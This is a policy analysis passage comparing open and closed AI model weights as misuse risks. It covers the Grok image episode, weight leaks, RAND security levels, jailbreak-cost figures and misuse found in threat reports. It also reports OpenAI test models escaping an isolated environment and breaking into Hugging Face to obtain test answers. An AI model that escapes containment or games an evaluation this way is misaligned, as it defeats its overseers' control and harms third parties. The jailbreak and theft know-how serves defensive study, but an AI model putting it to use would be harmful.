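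Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured what remained. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected about two million public conversations with Grok. About 50,000 of these contained a Grok-generated image that they could still retrieve. An open-weight model from Alibaba flagged 2,643 of those as containing a sexualised image of a real person, made at a user's request. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the 50,000. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so those may have been consensual.

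The fall from 41% or 65% to 3% mixes two measures. Fontana and colleagues counted conversations instead of images and required an explicit request, whereas the January counts went by appearance alone. X's restrictions very probably helped, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. They did not end the problem, since confirmed cases turned up throughout the five weeks.

The study also gives a rough idea of how common harmful intent can be. The confirmed cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of those in the sample who had requested an image. That is about one in 24, compared with the one in 10,000 assumed in the example above. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases. X could have closed their accounts, but the developers of Stable Diffusion had no way to cut off individual users.

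The episode grew so large partly because the tool was easy to use. According to Fontana and colleagues, making and sharing such an image used to mean finding a capable tool, obtaining photographs of the target, generating the picture in private and posting it somewhere. On X, a user could do all of this with one public reply. Conger and colleagues compare the result with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual imagery, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose, since a video takes more work than an edited photograph and a forum shows only what its members choose to post. Still, a model whose weights stayed private produced more of this material in nine days than any known public collection held.

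The Grok episode is therefore strong evidence that keeping weights private is not enough, but weaker evidence that hosted services and open weights are equally risky. A well-run service would have blocked far more requests, and X greatly reduced the number of images within two weeks once it chose to act. Nobody could do the same with the adapted copies of Stable Diffusion and Flux, which people can use privately and for more explicit pictures. No one knows whether Grok or the open models have produced more of these images overall, because only Grok's use left a public record.

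### What regulators did about it

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations within weeks. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal case against X on 12 January. Three days later Ofcom (2026) called X's new restrictions "a welcome development" but kept the case open. It can fine X £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. By 14 October, when Ofcom last updated its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it had narrowed the inquiry to X's duties on illegal content and had not reached a finding. Around that time, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the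 subjects had not consented.

Ofcom has a case because people share things on X. *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a note by the law firm Katten, explains that British law treats an AI-generated image on a social network like any other user's post. A chatbot falls outside the law if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography.

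The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The investigation was still unresolved in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce its existing ones.

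The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies to systems based on what they generate, and its wording does not distinguish between open and closed models. Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

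A company like xAI can comply with the ban by changing its service, but smaller operators may ignore it. A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. Regulators can try to block those sites, but there is no site to block when someone runs an adapted copy of Flux on a home computer.

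## Leaks and thefts of closed models

X could restrict Grok because the image model ran on xAI's own computers. A developer can do this only while nobody else has the weights, and under premise 2, closed weights tend to be leaked or stolen. To test that premise, we need to look at how models have leaked or been stolen so far, and at how well the leading companies protect the weights they haven't released.

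People use the word "leak" for several different losses. In a public leak, anyone can get the weights, as after a deliberate release, but the developer has not chosen the timing or prepared for it. In a secret theft, only the thief gets them, and the developer may never notice. Unauthorised use is a milder loss, in which outsiders get into a hosted service but don't obtain the weights. The developer can lock them out once it finds them, but it can't take back what they have already made with the model.

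*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, April 2026) blurs the distinction between gaining access to a model and obtaining its weights. The users had reached a hosted model, and nobody had copied its weights. Supporting Premise 2 requires cases in which the weights were leaked or stolen.

### Models that became public

In October 2022, someone stole the image model of NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating anime-style pictures. The thief broke into the company's GitHub account and other code repositories, and the source code and weights were soon circulating over BitTorrent. The model was closed, since NovelAI had offered it only as a hosted service, but the company had built it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download. The leak most clearly harmed NovelAI's own business. It also gave hobbyists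 a better anime model, which they merged with other versions of Stable Diffusion and shared.

Meta's LLaMA was much closer to the frontier. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that on 24 February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Futurism's *Loose Lips* reasoned that the source was most likely someone Meta had given early access.

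The file spread faster than Meta could respond. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone had proposed adding the BitTorrent link to Meta's GitHub page. Meta sent takedown requests, but these did not stop people from sharing the file over BitTorrent. The largest of the four LLaMA models had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the smallest took up 14 gigabytes. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that could run the smaller models on a laptop.

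Meta defended its approach, acknowledging only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how the company had assessed the risks beforehand. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread widely because there was little to prevent it.

The senators and CyberScoop mostly warned about harm that might happen. CyberScoop mentioned spam and disinformation, as well as malware made by people skilled enough to fine-tune the model, but it reported no case of anyone using the leaked weights for these purposes. Any later harm would be hard to trace to the leak, partly because Meta offered Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its terms in July 2023, and criminals could then use a Llama model without the leaked file.

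Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still had no permission to use it, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it. This is a good argument that a leak can be worse than an open release. Both give criminals the weights, but a leak leaves law-abiding companies and universities without a licence, so society benefits less. In LLaMA's case, this disadvantage ended within months because Meta released a successor.

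The third well-known leak, in January 2024, was of a Mistral model. An anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "Miqu", and a link appeared on 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was the company's and said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. Mensch did not try to have it removed, and suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. Hobbyists built variants of it, as they had with the NovelAI model. No public account links it to a particular crime.

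*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, counts at least one and arguably two permanent leaks of models that were near the frontier when they leaked, citing LLaMA and the Mistral model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which works on the dangers of highly capable AI, cited the same two cases to NTIA as precedents.

LLaMA and Miqu leaked after their developers had already given the weights to outsiders, LLaMA through a gated download and Miqu on a customer's computers. These leaks are strong evidence that weights get out once a developer gives them to many people who have only promised not to share them. They are much weaker evidence of what happens when a company keeps the weights on its own servers. Of the three leaks, only NovelAI's was from such a company, and NovelAI was a small company with an adapted copy of an open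 model.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Named partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with about 40 other organisations, could use a hosted version to fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

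A small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos the same day, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used a private Discord channel to collect information about unreleased models. One member apparently worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of earlier ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that this guess drew on information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, reported that the group had three people and that Anthropic had since revoked their access.

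Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which a security researcher summarises in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gave a somewhat different account of how the intruders got in. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, which gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had accessed weights or customer data. This is probably the same incident, since Bloomberg's story appeared on 21 April, two weeks after the launch on 7 April.

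Anthropic could end the group's access completely because the group had only used the service. If the group had copied the weights, reacting within 90 minutes would have achieved nothing. Even without the weights, someone with worse intentions could have collected a stock of unknown software flaws in two weeks, and would still have had them after Anthropic revoked the key. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for attacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, also found no malicious activity on Mythos, although Anthropic can only report the misuse it detects.

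David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the partner companies, which made a lapse nearly inevitable. That seems right for hosted access, where one careless contractor can let outsiders in. Lindner also concluded that if a Discord group had got in, China must already have done so. This is a guess, and even if it is correct, China would have gained access to a service that Anthropic could switch off.

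### What is on record about theft

Attack Surface AI's 2026 assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, lists other lapses at the leading companies. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about the company's technology. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally revealed that Mythos existed by misconfiguring its website software, and it also exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In *Security*, a talk to AI researchers and policymakers, Thiergart (2025) mentioned a Google engineer who had taken more than 500 documents about chip design.

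None of these security failures was a theft of weights. Neither Attack Surface AI's list of lapses nor RAND's discussion of precedents includes a confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights.

We can learn fairly little about secret theft from that. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most skilled intruders of this kind go undiscovered for years. A state that had stolen a model would want to keep the theft secret, and the company might too, if it knew.

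Public leaks are different because people notice them. If the weights of a leading GPT, Claude or Gemini model were on BitTorrent, thousands of people would be running them within days, as they did with LLaMA. No such leak has become widely known since these companies began selling access, which is reasonable evidence that their main models have not leaked publicly so far.

### RAND's five security levels

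Whether this will last depends on how good the security is and who attacks it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to gain access to model weights, ranging from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. It then sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) that would probably stop each group, to give companies and governments a common scale.

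| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, fairly regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, and software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them |
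| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network, and eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes everything below it. A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another, since even a good firewall won't stop a bribed employee. RAND gives the example of a company with otherwise comprehensive security that has forgotten about a less secure copy of the weights, so an attacker who finds that copy can bypass the rest of the security.

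The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a capable state that had made the theft a priority. They also disagreed about how many employees should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

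In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". It also believed that standard industry methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a particular problem for closed models, because their developers sell access to them over the internet.

### Where the leading companies stand

AI companies do not usually publish their own RAND security level, so most ratings are outsiders' estimates. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies on protection against state attackers. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. Researchers at some companies still had model weights on their laptops.

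About a year later, Attack Surface AI put the leading companies at roughly SL3. It credited Anthropic with some measures from higher levels, such as letting only approved programs run. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its network, but it does so through network settings, while SL4 would require the limit to be built into the hardware.

According to rud.is, Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that can chain together unknown software flaws, and says no frontier developer can currently stop them. The August report lists ten controls, including a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. The public version withholds the caveats on six of them and doesn't identify which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

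These estimates suggest that a typical criminal gang would probably fail to steal the weights of a leading closed model, and that a capable state might well succeed. Two of the estimates could be pessimistic because they come from people who want the companies to spend more on security, but Anthropic has no obvious reason to understate its own defences.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for the top security level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with help from security staff at several AI companies. They assume attackers comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They propose keeping the weights on a network with no outside connections, in enclaves that run only tested and signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent anyone from sending the weights out even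 if every other measure failed.

The draft is meant to enable companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips with stronger protections. AI Lab Watch, a critical blog, doubted that the companies were on track to stop state-level theft by 2027, and noted that Anthropic had promised a standard for this but had not specified it.

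Even if the companies reach SL5 on schedule, it might not protect the models they sell. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that uses its best models internally to automate its own research and depends less on customers. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart called it an open question whether a company could keep serving a model to users at SL5 at all. A hosted service needs some connection to the public, and an attacker could try to exploit any such connection.

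### From past leaks to future ones

Past leaks are therefore weaker evidence that closed weights will leak than they first appear to be. The best-known leaks involved files that developers had distributed, and a developer can avoid repeating them by keeping its files to itself. MIRI told NTIA that weights tend to be safer when fewer places store them, because each place can have better protection. Putting a model on consumer devices, for example, means more people could share it and thieves have more machines to attack.

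The number of people with access matters in the same way as the number of capable attackers did earlier. If each person who can copy the weights has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in a given year, the risk of at least one leak that year is about 3% with 30 people and 63% with 1,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, the calculation ignores outside attackers, and poor morale or lax monitoring would raise everyone's chances at once. Still, the calculation explains why some of RAND's experts cared so much about reducing access to the low tens. At the other extreme, Meta gave LLaMA's weights to anyone whose application it approved.

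The size of modern models also helps defenders. Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, which a thief could send in about 47 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. If the company capped outgoing data at one megabyte a second, the transfer would take 32 days, giving the security team far longer to notice. A compressed copy would halve that time. Text answers are tiny by comparison, so in principle a server can still deliver them under a tight cap. But a popular service sends out an enormous amount of text in total, and RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits would work without hurting legitimate use.

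In its August report, Anthropic named three other trends that raise the risk of theft. The company keeps adding computing capacity from different providers, some with less mature security than others, which is the opposite of what MIRI recommends. AI is also improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defences. And theft becomes more attractive as companies close off other ways of getting unrestricted use of a model, for instance by checking customers' identities or making distillation harder. A company that polices its hosted service well therefore also has to guard its weights better.

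A thief may not need a model's weights if the methods used to make them are easier to steal. In a 2026 follow-up to its original study, RAND pointed out that a company can centralise and secure weights, whereas research know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Thiergart noted that a valuable secret might be only a couple of lines of code, too short for any limit on outgoing data to catch. But someone who steals know-how still has to pay for the training, so states and large companies are much better placed to use this route than ordinary criminals.

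On the middle reading of the argument, misuse risk follows wide availability, so it matters who is likely to steal a model. Companies at around SL3 are most exposed to theft by capable states, and a state gains most from a stolen model by keeping it secret. Such a theft could be very serious for national security, but it would not put the model in the hands of fraudsters or terrorists. The people most likely to publish weights are aggrieved employees, hackers who want attention and careless customers. SL3 is supposed to stop the employees and hackers, and a company can prevent leaks by customers by not giving them the weights.

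A secret copy can still become public later. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency, and criminals and states soon used them. One of the tools helped spread the WannaCry ransomware, which according to RAND infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A model stolen by a state could likewise leak unless the state guards it carefully.

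The claim that closed weights will leak can mean that at least one leading model will leak or that a particular model will. Suppose that five companies each have a 5% chance per year of a public leak. The chance of at least one leak is 23% in a single year and 54% over three years. But any particular model still has a 95% chance of staying private for a year, which may be most of the time that it is better than any model people can already download. Publishing its weights would raise the probability that the public has them within that year from 5% to 100%. The possibility of a leak makes a deliberate release nearly harmless only if the leak is almost certain and would come soon. LLaMA's weights became public within a week, but Meta was already sending copies to researchers outside the company.

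## How far closed access protects against misuse

Even if a company keeps its model's weights secure, criminals can still use the model as customers. Grok showed how much misuse a hosted service can allow, but its controls were weak. The strong reading depends on a demanding form of premise 3, and to judge that form we also need to know how well controls work when a company makes a serious effort.

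### What a provider can do

A provider can choose whom to serve. Anthropic, for example, does not offer Claude in some countries. Some tasks, such as probing a network for weaknesses, are useful to both attackers and defenders. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic now sends the riskier ones through a programme for verified security workers. On its most capable models, Anthropic also blocks requests for things like ransomware as they arrive.

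A provider can detect some misuse only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to get restricted European goods to Russia through other countries, apparently for defence customers. Each request, such as one for a price quote or a list of suppliers, looked ordinary by itself.

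Once a provider finds a customer misusing its model, it can close the customer's accounts, warn any victims, and pass what it knows to the authorities and other AI companies. It can also fix the model or withdraw it.

None of these controls apply to someone who runs a copy of the weights on their own machines. A company that hosts an open-weight model can use the same controls on its customers, but a customer it bans can download the weights or find another host.

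### How hard the safeguards are to get past

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

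The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies enormously. AISI measures it in hours of expert time. Two further results come from an AISI researcher's talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, and from a New York Times story that The Star ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The research non-profit FAR.AI measures the effort in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four hosted models and estimated what an attacker with its tools would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given field.

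| Source | Model | Type of misuse | Effort to get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | A leading model | Biology | 10 minutes |
| AISI | A leading model released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| *State of Jailbreaks* | A single model | Biology | About 5 hours |
| *State of Jailbreaks* | The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| The Star | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in spring 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |
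| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Chemical, biological and cyber attacks | No universal jailbreak found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| FAR.AI | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same | Under $300 |
| FAR.AI | xAI's Grok 4.5 | The same | $58, or $24 for cyber attacks alone |

The best safeguards have clearly improved, and they improved because companies chose to work on them. AISI found that differences in models' capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well they resisted attack. Companies have also concentrated on biology, where they fear the worst outcomes and where few legitimate users need the blocked material.

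FAR.AI's failure to break the two strongest models is consistent with AISI's record of breaking every system it has tested, because FAR.AI automatically combined known techniques while AISI's experts invent new ones. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI warns that a skilled attacker would find many more vulnerabilities, and that its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its own tools.

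For someone who wants a few dangerous answers quickly, the least protected hosted models in the table are little harder to misuse than a downloaded model. The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is below the $200 budget within which Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B. AISI also found that open-weight models took about as long to attack as hosted models from the less careful providers.

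A provider that learns of a jailbreak can stop it, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. FAR.AI argues that attackers refused by one model will try others, so everyone's security depends on the available model with the weakest safeguards. This is a fair criticism of Google and xAI, but it also applies to open weights. FAR.AI says that defences already exist for every weakness it found, so a careless provider could catch up with the best, whereas the developer of an open-weight model could improve only its next release.

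### What the companies have caught

Even a well-defended service can help criminals a lot, because filters cover only some kinds of request and AISI found that models answered certain malicious questions without any jailbreak. The companies' threat reports describe some of the resulting misuse.

In November 2025, Anthropic stopped an espionage campaign that had broken into government and infrastructure systems in several countries. According to Guru and colleagues, the attackers set the direction and controlled the final removal of data, while Claude carried out most of the steps in between. By the time of Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals and lone activists were working the same way. A French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14 of them. The activist stole records of party members and donors, and built a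 site where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Spies whom Anthropic links to the Russian state took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company.

Anthropic banned the accounts it found in these cases, but only after the attackers had done serious damage. The activist's campaign lasted a month and ran entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the requests appeared to come from those customers. Identity checks are less useful when criminals can use stolen keys from customers who have already passed them.

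Anthropic caught some influence operations earlier. A French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified had attracted few readers when it removed the account. Anthropic found another operation, which placed pro-Russian stories on a radio station in the Central African Republic, after a tip from outside investigators. Investigators can also report operations that use open-weight models, but the developer would have no account to close.

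Banning accounts does not always stop misuse. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. The request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Filters stopped many of its requests but let others through. By the time Anthropic banned the group, it had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

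Other cases are more encouraging. In one, a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest. Anthropic judged that these models had mostly provided clerical help. It does not claim that this researcher or any other scientist in the report intended harm.

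Such reports don't clearly show how fast misuse is growing. Guru and colleagues rated 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they considered at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and they included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail. Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. It developed tools such as malware for 69% of them, while 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered.

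We also can't tell from the reports how much of this harm would have happened anyway. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work faster and less error-prone. Anthropic points out that none of the hacking operations in its September report relied on a wholly new technique. It believes the main change was that one person could do work that used to require a skilled team.

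### Do attackers prefer hosted or open models?

Criminals go to considerable trouble to use leading hosted models. They steal access keys and trade them through brokers. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Another group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their passwords.

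Criminals would have less reason to steal access to closed models if open-weight models were just as useful to them, so the thefts are some evidence that closed models were better at what they wanted in 2026. But a criminal might choose a stolen Claude account even over an equally good open model, because the victim pays for the computing and the activity appears under the victim's name. Running the largest open-weight models takes hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips.

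The larger problem with this evidence is that a company can observe only the use of its own service. Someone who plans a fraud with a downloaded model on a home computer will not appear in a report by Anthropic or OpenAI. There are many known cases of hosted misuse and few involving open weights, but we would see much the same pattern whether open-weight misuse was rare or common. The *Public Safety* chapter of NTIA's 2024 report mentions one case in which the open-weight model Llama 2 may have helped attackers obtain employees' login details.

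The companies sometimes see evidence that their users also use other models. Anthropic found a Chinese military researcher who was using Claude to build software for jamming radars and choosing air-defence targets, with Taiwan as the default scenario. The researcher also ran a separate model on an internal network and had connected the software to it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reported that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

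The developer of the chikungunya platform set it up to send more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would reject, and tested that these requests didn't reach Claude by mistake. This supports the earlier assumption that some people switch when a service blocks them, but we can't tell from it how many do. The one alternative that Anthropic identifies more closely was a competitor's model, which may well have been hosted.

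### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, closed models broke into another company without any customer misusing them. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offered to customers, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and left off its customer filters to measure their full abilities. For safety, it relied on an isolated test environment with no direct connection to the internet.

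The models found a way out through a previously unknown flaw in a supporting program. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in using login credentials exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own software. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible, or whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an open one. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. It had missed earlier signs, including unusual network activity that a monitoring tool flagged on 27 June. Staff traced that activity to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no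 need to stop it.

This is weak evidence for premise 3, because no outside user was involved and OpenAI had switched off the controls whose strength is in question. OpenAI says its customer filters would have flagged the models' work as unsafe. It also found that running the models with the instructions and software that customers get in Codex, its coding tool, could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of the original level. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result, but the safeguards would plausibly have made a large difference.

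The incident is much better evidence that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. Developers run their own models, sometimes without the controls they impose on customers. A rule about publishing weights would not have applied to this test. However, after the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, an option that the developer of an open-weight model lacks.

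The break-in also gives some idea of what a capable model can do without safeguards, as a criminal would run a downloaded one. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expects that open-weight models will soon be capable of this sort of hacking and that somebody will strip the safeguards from each new release. If so, the incident is at least as much evidence against publishing such models as it is against closed developers.

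Hugging Face's investigation, however, is one of the best arguments for open weights. The company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained many real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. None of the attacker's data, or the passwords and keys it referred to, left the company. Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

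OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the models could do the work but refused because the providers could not verify that the request came from the victim. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. Enrolling such companies before an attack would solve much of the problem, though they would still have to send sensitive evidence to an outside provider. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

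### When open weights are riskier than a service

Hugging Face gave NTIA three conditions for closed access to protect against misuse: the misuse needs fine-tuning that the API does not offer, software can easily recognise the misuse, and the safeguards withstand basic evasion.

Under the second and third conditions, the service can stop the misuse. If it can't, an attacker has little reason to look for the weights. The first condition is easier to meet than it looks, because removing a model's refusals is a kind of fine-tuning that a careful provider would not allow. An attacker whom a service reliably blocks may therefore need the weights even if the model already knows everything the attacker wants to ask. How far closed access protects against misuse therefore depends mostly on whether providers can recognise the misuse and make their safeguards hold.

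Biology comes closest to meeting all three conditions, at least for the dangers that companies have prepared for. Filters stopped the chikungunya request and kept the bird flu researcher on weak models, and AISI's experts need hours to get past the best defences. Fine-tuning can matter too. NTIA cites Evo, an openly released model of DNA. Less than a month after its release, somebody had fine-tuned it on data about the shells of viruses that infect humans. An open-weight model that matched the best closed ones in biology would give a would-be poisoner or terrorist help that a closed service with good safeguards now refuses.

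The case for closed access is weaker with expert researchers, whose requests can serve medicine or weapons equally well. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other scientists worked on toxins largely unhindered, since Anthropic designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

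Cyber attacks meet the conditions only on some services. Software can recognise attack code, but defenders need to submit the same material, so a provider that blocks it will also block people like Hugging Face's investigators unless it checks who they are. Of the four models FAR.AI tested, two withstood its attacks and two were broken for under $300. The hackers in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and apparently needed no special fine-tuning. Open weights of equal ability would therefore give attackers a real advantage over a strict provider's service. The advantage is smaller while the safeguards on a model like Grok 4.5 can be broken for $24, and it then consists mainly of privacy and freedom from bans.

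Closed access protects least against fraud. A message asking someone to pay a fake invoice can be identical to one about a real invoice, so a filter can't reliably tell them apart. Scammers don't need fine-tuning to get such messages, and safeguards tend to be weaker outside biology. NTIA suggested in 2024 that phishing and similar deception might be where open weights would help attackers most in the near term. AI may well help scammers a great deal, but publishing the weights adds little when a hosted model will write the same message. The main benefit of open weights to a scammer is that no provider can close their account. This matters most to large operations, such as the network of fake dating apps that Anthropic shut out of Claude, because a provider can recognise a pattern across thousands of requests even when each one looks harmless.

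## Why release cannot be undone, and what can be built in beforehand

Closed access still allows a lot of misuse, but a provider that finds a problem can correct it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. That August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found a similar flaw in that model, OpenAI could have published a better one, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses these two cases to show what a developer gives up by publishing weights.

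### The case against publishing dangerous weights

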